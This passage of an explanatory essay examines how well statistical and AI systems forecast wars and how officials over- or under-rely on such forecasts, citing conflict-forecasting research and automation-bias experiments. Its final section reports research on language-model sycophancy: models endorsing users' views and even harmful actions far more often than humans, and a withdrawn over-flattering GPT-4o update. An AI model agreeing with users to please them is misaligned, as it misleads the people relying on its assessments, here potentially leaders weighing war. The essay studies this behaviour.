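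Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that this difficulty may be permanent. Forecasters may get good at anticipating crises, he wrote, but their predictions of which crises become wars will probably be little better than chance. If the two governments could see that a crisis would end in war, they would have a reason to settle, so whether it ends in war depends on what they could not see. The argument is strong where private information causes war but weaker where overconfidence does, since leaders' misjudgements might follow a pattern that outsiders can learn. The difference between 70% and 37% also suggests that observable facts have some predictive value even within a crisis.

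The balance of power between countries helps little in forecasting war. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online course in peace science, analyses armed confrontations between 1816 and 2014. Stronger countries were more likely to start a confrontation with weaker ones. But when the analysis considered only whether a pair of countries had a confrontation, and not who started it, unequal pairs had fewer. The chapter treats these results as support for rival theories, although both could be true at once. In both analyses, the predicted change in the chance of a confrontation was negligible.

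### What the VIEWS project can and cannot see

The most developed public forecasts of political violence come from the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a project of researchers in Uppsala and Oslo. It predicts how many people will die in armed conflict each month in each country and in each square of a grid, with squares roughly 55 kilometres wide. Most of this violence occurs in civil wars, so VIEWS does not directly test how well models can forecast war between states. Its limits are still informative because it has far more data than any model of interstate war.

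In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), the project invited other teams to forecast the same deaths and to publish their forecasts before the events. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2024), thirteen teams entered 23 models covering July 2024 to June 2025. Each model had to give a range of possible death tolls with their probabilities, which was new in this field. The organisers required this because severe tension can last a long time before it turns into open violence, so the best single guess for most places is usually zero, even where the danger is real. The entries were to compete with simple benchmark models (Hegre and colleagues, 2025). The main measure extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to numbers, in effect by scoring the forecast at every possible death toll and adding up the errors.

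Past violence is the best predictor of future violence. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports that the most powerful inputs in existing models are calculated from earlier death counts, such as the number of deaths last month or the time since the last fighting. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) adds that current systems are much better at identifying places at risk than at predicting when conflict will break out there, and that single-number forecasts are often little or no better than simple rules of thumb.

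*The geometry of conflict* (2026) maps predicted and actual deaths along the border between Kenya and Somalia. For the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid squares, but only 7 squares reached that level. The forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. A rival model, which matches the shape of recent trends to similar past episodes, predicted 8 squares. The paper presents this rival model, and the example was chosen to favour it, but similar blurring would be expected from any model that minimises average error by relying on the previous year's pattern of deaths.

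Such a model adjusts slowly when conditions change. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) mapped where another forecasting method was right and wrong. After the Nigerian army began a hard offensive against the Islamist group Boko Haram in February 2015, violence in the north-east fell, but the model kept predicting fighting there. Meanwhile, it missed new fighting in Mali and in the borderlands of Sudan and South Sudan. The paper defends some of the false alarms because the long-term danger in north-eastern Nigeria had never gone away. That defence could satisfy an aid agency deciding where to keep food stocks, but it is little help to a government that wants to know whether a neighbour will attack this spring. Recent deaths, the best predictor, can't warn of a war between two states that have had none between them.

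### Who would win

For decades researchers have estimated countries' relative strength with the Composite Indicator of National Capability. It averages a country's shares of the world's military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. Dividing one side's score by the sum of both sides' scores gives the capability ratio, a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a chance of winning.

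Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the capability ratio, which averages six components by a fixed formula, was "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how militarised disputes end. They then gave the same data to a combination of machine-learning models that could learn how much each component mattered and in what combinations. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score estimates the probability that one country would defeat the other. It predicted outcomes roughly ten times better than the capability ratio.

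This is a real gain, and it came from better use of old data rather than from new intelligence. But the old ratio had almost no predictive power, so a tenfold improvement can still be modest. For example, if the old ratio removed 1% of the error made by a forecaster who knows only how often each outcome occurs, a measure ten times better would remove 10%. Militarised disputes also include threats and shows of force, and most never become wars. A model that accurately predicts who backs down over a seized fishing boat may still be poor at predicting the result of an invasion.

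*Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013), however, found that relative military capability explained victory in wars between states more powerfully and consistently than wealth or democracy did. The two findings are compatible, because the other one covers disputes of all kinds, not just wars, and because the best of three predictors may still leave a great deal unexplained. A sensible reading is that strength matters a lot on average, but that an index of steel and population is a crude measure of it for any one war. The index omits morale, training, leadership and possible help from allies.

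### How long it would last and what it would cost

Models of how long wars last use some of the same inputs, plus others such as terrain, distance and each side's strategy. A common method estimates the chance that a war will end in a given month if it has lasted until then. This lets researchers include ongoing wars, even though they know only how long those wars have lasted so far. Leaving them out would remove many of the longest wars and make wars look shorter than they are.

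A good forecast of a war's duration gives a range of possible lengths and their probabilities, and the range can be very wide. Suppose a planned war has an 80% chance of ending in one month and a 20% chance of lasting five years. The most likely length is one month, but the average is almost thirteen months. Both figures summarize the forecast correctly, but a minister who hears only "most likely one month" doesn't learn about the possible five-year war, which could ruin the country. The method VIEWS uses to score numerical forecasts would also suit forecasts of duration, but they can be scored only when the war ends, which may be long after the officials who commissioned them have left.

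To forecast a war's costs, military staffs also use campaign models, which simulate the fighting. Some parts of these models rest on physics, such as the range of a missile or the damage a warhead does to a runway, and engineers can test them. Other parts rest on guesses about how units behave, how fast commanders react and when soldiers give up. Probasco and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Minguela-Castro, Heradio and Cerrada, which found that few of the less physical tactical or operational models had ever been adequately validated. Militaries still give them to commanders to help them think through the many factors in a campaign. That use is defensible as long as nobody treats the resulting casualty figure as a measurement.

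A forecast can also be right about victory but badly misleading about the war's toll. In 2003 American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, as optimists expected, but they stayed in Iraq for more than eight years.

### Why past wars are a poor guide to the next one

All these models depend on the next war resembling earlier ones in the ways that matter. A difference between the cases a model was trained on and the case it is applied to is called distribution shift. Probasco and colleagues give civilian examples. Models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A system trained to spot flooded buildings in aerial pictures of Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the buildings and landscape look different. War offers fewer chances than these civilian uses to check a model's output and notice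 that it is failing.

Models also have few wars to learn from. The standard historical dataset, Correlates of War, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. Only a handful of these are wars since 1945 in which a large state invaded a smaller neighbour by land. Probasco and colleagues argue that adding simulated wars helps only if the simulation represents reality well, which engineers can check for missiles, tanks and ships but not for social and political decisions.

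New weapons make past wars a poorer guide to future ones. Nothing in the record of 1973 or 1991 shows what cheap drones do to an armoured column. Opponents also adapt, and may adapt to the forecast itself. Weather is hard to predict beyond a week or so, even though storms don't respond to forecasts. An army that learns where the enemy expects it will go elsewhere if it can. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting an enemy's next move to predicting an opponent's choice in rock, paper, scissors. They were responding to, among others, a Russian statement about the prospect of AI "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment". They point out that more data may show very precisely that a coin lands heads half the time and still not reveal how it will land next.

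The historical record also contains only the wars that leaders chose to fight, a defect that more careful measurement would not fix. Suppose that in each of 100 disputes, one state looks twice as strong as its rival on paper. The stronger state would win 40% of the time against the 50 rivals whose soldiers are determined, and 80% of the time against the other 50. The dataset doesn't record determination, but the stronger states' leaders have some sense of it, and they attack only 10 of the determined rivals and 40 of the others. The record then shows 36 victories in 50 wars, a success rate of 72%.

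A model fitted to this record will estimate a 72% chance of winning for the next leader who is twice as strong as his rival. If he is hesitating because the enemy seems determined, his real chance is 40%. His hesitation is a better guide to his chances than the model, which has no way to represent it. If he attacks because of the model's estimate, he starts the kind of war that earlier leaders mostly had the sense to avoid.

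Selection can also distort the record the other way. Weak states that expect to lose often give in without a fight, so those that do fight may be tougher than their measured strength suggests. A model fitted to the resulting wars would underrate the stronger side's chances in a new dispute. Without knowing why leaders chose war or peace in each case, an analyst can't tell which distortion is larger.

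The forecasts of a quick Russian victory in 2022 had several of these problems at once. Fox News reported that General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full invasion. Vladimir Putin apparently expected a quick victory too. These were human judgements, but a model trained on the available record would probably have produced a similar forecast. Russia was spending roughly ten times as much on its military as Ukraine, had beaten Georgia in five days in 2008, and had taken Crimea in 2014 almost without a fight.

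However, the Ukrainian army had changed since 2014, after eight years of fighting in the Donbas and reforming itself with Western help. The American warnings also gave the defenders some chance to adapt, and shortly before the invasion Ukraine moved many of its aircraft and air defences away from the positions Russia knew about. Above all, Ukrainians were willing to fight, which indexes of steel, energy and population do not measure. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March 2022 that he had doubted Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment on his part.

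A single failed forecast may be bad luck. The forecasts of 2022 are harder to excuse because so many of them left out the same thing, as did the sources a model would have relied on.

### How well AI forecasters do now

The models described so far learn from tables of past conflicts. Newer forecasting systems, which have improved quickly, use large language models. They search the news, write arguments for and against an outcome, and estimate its probability, often by averaging several attempts.

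The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional human forecasters answer the same questions without seeing each other's answers. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten best bots into a team, did the same for the professionals, and compared the two. On a yes-or-no question the comparison takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened, multiplied by 100. Zero means that they did equally well. A score of −20 means, roughly, that the bots typically gave the true outcome about four-fifths of the probability that the professionals gave it. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores since the series began:

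| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the last two seasons is too small to distinguish from luck, though they keep some advantage as individuals. In summer 2026 the four best forecasters were all human, but humans held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and all 274 together scored −12.08.

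Other comparisons give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 it announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, its own benchmark. The comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it planned a new round for the autumn. By August 2026, de Neufville had dropped his view of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). AI agents then held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both humans and AI.

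AI now forecasts politics about as well as very skilled people, but there are several reasons to doubt that this skill extends to the result of a war that has not yet begun.

The spring questions all resolved between January and May 2026. Two typical ones were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Geopolitics was one of seventeen categories. The present is a good guide to the near future on questions like these, and Metaculus told its own bots to "put extra weight on the status quo outcome", on the ground that change is usually slow. That advice is sound for a tournament, but it is a poor guide to an invasion, which ends the status quo, or to the course of a war that hasn't started, which has no status quo to extrapolate from. The bots also do well partly because they find and use recent news, which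 contains little information about how a future war would go.

ForecastBench includes some questions on armed conflict, generated from a database of political violence. As with VIEWS, a system can answer many of these by looking up recent levels of violence and working out how often they change. The benchmark's other questions come from prediction markets and require more judgement about unusual events. In July 2026 an AI system ranked above the superforecasters on these market questions for the first time, which is the more impressive result. However, forecasters can see the market price when they answer, so some of their accuracy may come from that price.

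Researchers cannot easily test the models on old wars, because a language model asked in 2026 to forecast the 1991 Gulf War has been trained on accounts of how it ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) points to evidence that telling a model to disregard the outcome does not make it forecast as if it had never been trained on it. The study therefore used a conflict that began after the models' training had finished. This is a much better test, but it covers only one war at a time. The paper also cites 2025 work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that models revised their forecasts too little and inconsistently when given new evidence. Newer models may have improved on this.

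A leader wants to know what would happen if he attacked. If he decides against it, nobody learns whether the forecast was right, and no forecasting tournament can fill that gap in the evidence. Only forecasts for wars that went ahead are scored, so systems that are too optimistic tend to have their forecasts tested more often than systems that are too pessimistic.

Officials would not necessarily do better without AI. They usually face the same shortage of data, and those in Friedman's surveys were far too sure of their answers. A system that has learned from thousands of short questions not to assign 90% probabilities too readily may keep some of that caution when forecasting war. That is a reasonable hope, but nobody has enough scored forecasts of war outcomes to confirm it.

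### What a single number hides

How a system presents its answer matters a lot. Probasco and colleagues contrast two messages. One reads "there is a 90% chance of an uprising." The other states that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90% of the cases in which analysts had observed three particular indicators. The arithmetic behind them may be identical, but the short message sounds like a fact about the country. The longer one gives an officer reason to ask how many cases there were, who collected them, and whether this country is like the others.

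A success rate based on a few wars is less certain than the same rate based on many. If attackers won three out of four comparable wars, their success rate is 75%, the same as if they had won 300 out of 400. By the usual 95% standard, the larger sample is consistent with a true rate between about 70% and 79%, while the sample of four is consistent with anything from 19% to 99%. These ranges account only for chance. They assume that the wars really are comparable, that the dataset is free of selection bias, and that the enemy will fight as earlier enemies did. The uncertainty those assumptions add can't be calculated from data that depend on them.

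A language model can describe these doubts if someone asks, but an analyst may leave them out when putting the figure on a briefing slide for a cabinet meeting. The cabinet then cannot tell whether a 75% estimate is based on four wars or four hundred. In the earlier example of two evenly matched states, a combined error of more than 20 percentage points was enough to rule out a settlement. An estimate based on four past wars could be off by more than that even if the analysis contained no mistakes.

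## When officials defer to a machine and when they ignore it

In the example of two evenly matched states, a settlement depended on how much weight each leader gave the adviser's figure. Real officials may give a machine's forecast far too much weight or almost none. Either mistake can contribute to war, because a leader may believe an optimistic forecast that is wrong or dismiss a pessimistic one that is right. Psychologists and political scientists have measured both tendencies, though mostly on tasks much simpler than forecasting a war.

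### Relying on a machine too much

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can develop gradually. An operator begins by checking the software's answers against other evidence. The answers are nearly always right, so checking starts to feel like wasted effort and he does it less. Eventually he relies on the answers instead of other evidence and is unlikely to notice when one is wrong.

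Researchers divide the mistakes that come from deferring to software into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm. An intelligence office might miss a neighbour's mobilisation because its warning system covers only rail traffic and the troops moved by road. In an error of commission, a person acts on incorrect output. An analyst might read several reports that enemy soldiers are determined to fight and still pass on the software's forecast of a quick victory.

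*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants overlooked prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. But correct alerts greatly reduced errors, so removing the software would also have led to errors. Trained professionals make similar mistakes. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect reading of heart traces as atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases.

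Relying heavily on a machine is sometimes correct. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the flight computer handles the launch better than they do. Kahn (2025) uses this example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* to argue that putting a human in charge of a machine doesn't automatically make it safer. The Navy can justify the rule because it has seen a great many launches, but no government has a comparable record for forecasts of war.

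A better machine can also make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system is right 90 times in 100, and its user checks every answer and catches eight of the ten mistakes, so two get through. If an improved version is right 97 times in 100 and the user therefore stops checking, all three mistakes get through, and the decisions are worse even though the system is better.

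Officials could come to trust AI forecasters too much. An official who has watched a system do well on fifty short-term questions may stop checking its answers, including its estimate of how an invasion would go.

### Rejecting a machine that is right

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's output when they should follow it. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress during a fight with Iranian gunboats, rejected that identification and acted on their own mistaken judgement.

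In the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to abandon it, even for a less accurate human forecaster, and were more forgiving of their own mistakes. People who had not seen its mistakes chose the algorithm more often than their own judgement. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that this result is narrower than the general distrust of algorithms it is often cited to show.

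### How far advice moves an estimate

Psychologists measure reliance on advice by asking for an estimate, giving the advice, and then asking again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moved:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a minister puts the chance of victory at 70%, a decision-support system puts it at 40%, and the minister lowers his estimate to 61%. He has given the system's advice a weight of (61 − 70) / (40 − 70), or 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored the advice, and 1 would mean he adopted it completely. This weight is w in the bargaining example.

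Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight, and could revise their guess. Some were told the advice came from an algorithm, others that it came from people in an earlier experiment. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it was attributed to the algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people. The algorithm also had more influence when participants forecast the popularity of songs (37% against 21%) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% against 26%). Academic researchers who tried to predict the result about attraction expected advice from people to have more influence.

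If leaders behaved like these participants, they would give an AI adviser more than the 20% weight that was just enough to make a settlement possible in the bargaining example. But in a later experiment in the same series, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts at work relied less on algorithmic advice than the lay participants did, and this made them less accurate. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* gives an example of the political questions used in this research, which asked for the probability of sanctions on a country in response to cyberattacks. Answering such questions is much closer to a cabinet's work than guessing weights from photographs, so the professionals' result deserves more attention here than the 0.45.

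One limit of the measure for decisions about war is that it doesn't show whether the person gave the advice the right weight. Logg and colleagues note that people generally do best by averaging their own estimate with that of one randomly chosen adviser, a weight of 0.5, but typically move only 30% to 35% of the way toward the adviser's estimate. A weight of 0.3 would be algorithm aversion if the forecasting system were excellent, but could be automation bias if the system had extrapolated from four poorly chosen wars.

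The measure also fails when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. Such advice may still make people more confident. In the photograph experiment, participants also gave the chance that their guess was within ten pounds of the truth. The average rose from 71% to 80% after advice from the algorithm, and from 71% to 75% after the same advice from people. A leader who expects a 70% chance of victory and receives a forecast of 70% may keep the same estimate but become more confident in it. If the system drew on the same reports he had already read, that extra confidence is overprecision.

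### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied reliance on AI in a military task by surveying 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail, and practised on five pictures. They then had ten timed rounds. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

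Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, meaning how much they knew about it, how familiar they were with it and whether they had used it. The rate was about 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for people with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most. It rose more steeply with familiarity alone, from 19% to 29%, before falling to 22%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

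Participants who changed their answers weren't necessarily wrong to do so, since the advice was often right. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI were more likely to change their answers in the right direction, which is some evidence that people with more background used the advice better. But few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions on AI correctly, and three-quarters scored below roughly a third of the maximum on the combined index. The rise in reliance among people with a little knowledge is therefore better established than the fall among experts. The rise is also more worrying, since many senior officials have probably used a chatbot but never studied how such systems fail.

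People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers after AI advice over 25% of the time, compared with 18% of the time for those who got every one right. The confident people in this task had shown they were good at it, whereas leaders planning a war are often confident without having shown such skill.

### The West Point experiment

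In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed it, for a very small amount of course credit. The study compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer by comparing the picture with a guide.

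| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Predicted rate of such switches when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to the AI's correct answer | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Average score in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |

The two sets of figures for wrong advice differ because they are based on different rounds. The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The 18.2% and 8.3% come from a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes to it. They are roughly twice as high, as expected given that the advice was wrong about half the time. The higher figures better measure how often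 people followed the AI when it was wrong. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

Kahn and colleagues count the 45.1% and 44.4% as algorithm aversion and conclude that the two groups were about equally prone to it. This is doubtful. Both percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the counts seem to include people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already correct and matched the advice.

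A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. About 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds should have come with correct advice. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in the practice rounds, about 200 of those rounds needed no correction. In the other 60 or so, correct advice could have fixed a wrong answer, and the cadets refused it in about 30. By the same calculation, the public refused it in about 300 of 380. The timed rounds were harder than the practice ones, so these numbers could be well off, but they suggest that the cadets may have been better than the public at accepting correct advice as well as at rejecting wrong advice. Even a real refusal may have shown confidence in the first answer rather than distrust of the machine, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge.

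The difference in following wrong advice is better supported, but its cause is unclear. The paper suggests that military education and training with AI may have helped. But the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on technical knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is reasonable, but the second is hard to accept for people in their early twenties.

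The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation, that the cadets followed wrong advice less often because they were better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, which gave many of them little reason to prefer their own answer to the machine's. The difference between the groups remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five pictures are a crude measure of skill. Participants' background in AI also did not predict who followed wrong advice, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to the cadets' greater knowledge of AI.

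The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the source of the advice had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether the source was human or AI made little difference. The comparison group hardly responded to the description of testing. The cadets' attention to testing would be useful in government, but an official with a war forecast usually has no test record to consult and no guide to compare the answer with. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers.

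### What officers do when lives are at stake

People may treat a machine's advice differently when following it could kill someone. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a realistic replica of a targeting system. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the system, especially when many civilians might die. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. The study found no evidence of automation bias.

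This is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers always defer to machines, but it mainly compares two sources of advice. Soldiers could approve fewer strikes on a machine's recommendation than on a human's and still approve too many. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) contrasted the result with reports that Israeli operators in Gaza had approved suggestions from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had decided to accept. If so, some of the deference was built into the military's rules, and an experiment on individuals would not detect it.

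It is also unclear whether more detail helps people judge better or just makes them more willing to agree. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reports more thoughtful evaluation with more detail, which is encouraging. But the extra detail in a war forecast might be a plausible story about how the enemy will collapse, which would encourage officials to trust the forecast without making it any better.

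In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior people in October 2023: officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many of the country's future generals and admirals. Each officer read about a large fictional war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the story, such as the technology's purpose, its precision and the number of civilians killed. He asked the officers how much they trusted the AI and converted their answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

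Civilian deaths affected officers' trust in AI the most, with the highest number reducing it by 0.31 compared with the lowest. The highest level of precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a system that kept some human control. Whether China or Russia had the same technology made no clear difference, so there was little sign that fear of falling behind made officers trust AI more.

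The officers were judging technology for tasks such as strikes, intelligence collection and relaying communications in a war already under way, although Lushenko presents the results as findings about strategic decisions. None of them had to decide whether to believe a forecast. People's stated trust can also differ from how they act, and Lushenko acknowledges that a survey can't reproduce the exhaustion and anxiety of a crisis. The result on precision is still informative. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% before trusting a strike system with no human to hold accountable. Engineers can measure accuracy for a system that identifies tanks, but not for one that forecasts who would win a war.

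### What to expect with a war forecast

No experiment has measured how far cabinet members follow an AI forecast when making a real decision about going to war. Existing studies still allow some predictions, but these are more certain for some features of the forecast than for others.

| Feature of the forecast | Likely effect on deference | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can quickly check it | Higher, among people without a firm view | Participants changed their answers more often in the harder aircraft rounds |
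| It rarely fails before a war starts | Higher | People tend to abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes |
| Many lives depend on it | Lower | Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes on AI intelligence, especially when many civilians might die |
| Officials have little time | Uncertain | The harder aircraft rounds combined shorter times with hidden features, and interruptions made no difference in the prescribing experiment |
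| The reader already has a strong view | Lower if the forecast is unwelcome, higher if it is welcome | People who did well in practice changed their answers less, and Pogrebna and Paul's participants tended to trust AI that agreed with them |

These pressures would affect people in the same government differently. A junior analyst with forty countries to cover and an hour to finish a briefing may have no firm view on most of them, and so may copy the system's estimate into the text. The president who reads the briefing may have held a view of the enemy for twenty years. The analyst is therefore more likely to show automation bias, and the president is more likely to show algorithm aversion, at least if the estimate is unwelcome to the president. If it is welcome, neither may question it. The president may also see the analyst's name on the briefing and think that a human expert reached the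 estimate independently.

High stakes offer less protection than the Israeli experiment might suggest, because distrusting the machine in that experiment meant approving fewer strikes. A leader who distrusts a machine's forecast of easy victory may also avoid a war, but one who distrusts a forecast of defeat may start one. Time pressure could lead officials either to defer to a machine or to ignore it. An official without an opinion may take the machine's answer because it is the quickest one available, while the crew of the Vincennes, also short of time, acted on what they already believed.

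An experiment that reports only the average weight people give to forecasts could miss the effect of trusting welcome forecasts more than unwelcome ones. Suppose a leader's true chance of victory is 50% but he believes it is 60%. A system forecasts 70% half the time and 30% the other half, so it is right on average. If he gives every forecast a weight of 0.3, his estimate becomes 63% or 51%, an average of 57%, so the advice reduces his overestimation. If he instead gives the welcome forecast a weight of 0.5 and the unwelcome one a weight of 0.1, his average weight is still 0.3, but his estimate becomes 65% or 57%, an average of 61%, so the advice makes him slightly more optimistic.

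## Models that agree with the person asking

In the example of the leader who trusted welcome forecasts more, the forecasts were right on average and the leader introduced the bias. A language model can introduce bias earlier, in the answers it gives him, if most of them are welcome. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give answers that match what users already believe or want to hear. If a president writes that the enemy's army is close to collapse and then asks for the model's assessment, the model may repeat his opinion and add reasons for it.

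### How training on approval teaches a model to agree

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it to give answers people like. In a common method, raters read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, which scores answers by predicting which ones raters prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

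Suppose raters slightly prefer answers that agree with a user's stated opinion, picking them 55 times in 100. The scoring model will then tend to give agreement a slightly higher score every time, so a language model trained to maximise the score may learn to agree in far more than 55% of cases. Raters often can't check which answer is right, and one that matches the user's opinion may look more sensible.

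Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in 2024, finding that human preference for sycophantic answers probably explains part of the behaviour (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’*). In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic. According to TechTarget, the company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback from users.

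The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Chatbots and Trust* that nothing about the technology makes chatbots sycophantic and that their makers chose to build them that way. OpenAI's withdrawn update supports him, since the company could undo what it had done. But Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that language models repeated users' views back to them even before any training on human approval, and that larger models did so more. Training on approval is therefore probably not the only cause, and a company that stopped using it might still have a sycophantic model.

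### How a question shapes the answer

A model can mislead a leader without flattering him. Suppose an intelligence service has 40 reports on the enemy's morale, 12 describing it as low and 28 as high. A minister asks for a summary of the evidence that morale is low, and the model accurately summarises the 12 reports. The minister gets a false impression of the enemy's morale because the summary leaves out the other 28. A dutiful human clerk might have done the same. A test that checks whether a model gives in to false claims would not detect the problem, because the summary contains none.

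"How can we take the capital within a week?" is a leading question of another kind, because it asks for a list of methods and presupposes that one of them will work. In their work on sycophancy, Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon treat simply answering such a question as a form of implicit agreement, because a model that only offers suggestions when a user states a view and asks what to do next leaves the view unchallenged.

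Small changes in wording also affect how sycophantic a chatbot is. O'Brien cites a working paper from Britain's AI Security Institute that found a chatbot was less sycophantic if it first turned the user's statement into a question. For example, "Our air force can destroy their missiles in two days" would become "Can our air force destroy their missiles in two days?" Daniel Khashabi, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told O'Brien that more emphatic users get more sycophantic answers. If this holds for advice on war, the leaders most certain of victory will get the least pushback from chatbots.

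### How often models agree, and what it does to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues published the best-known measurements of sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They counted approval of a user's actions as sycophancy, as well as agreement with factual claims. They gave three sets of prompts to 11 models and used another model to judge whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

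| Prompts | Endorsed by humans | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | About 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements describing harmful, deceitful or illegal actions | No comparison | 47% |

The study's headline result is that the models endorsed users 49% more often than humans did. This figure covers the first two sets (Stanford University, 2026) and appears to mean percentage points, since the models were 48 points above the human rate on the first set and 51 points above it on the second. On ordinary requests for advice, that would make the models more than twice as likely as humans to endorse the user.

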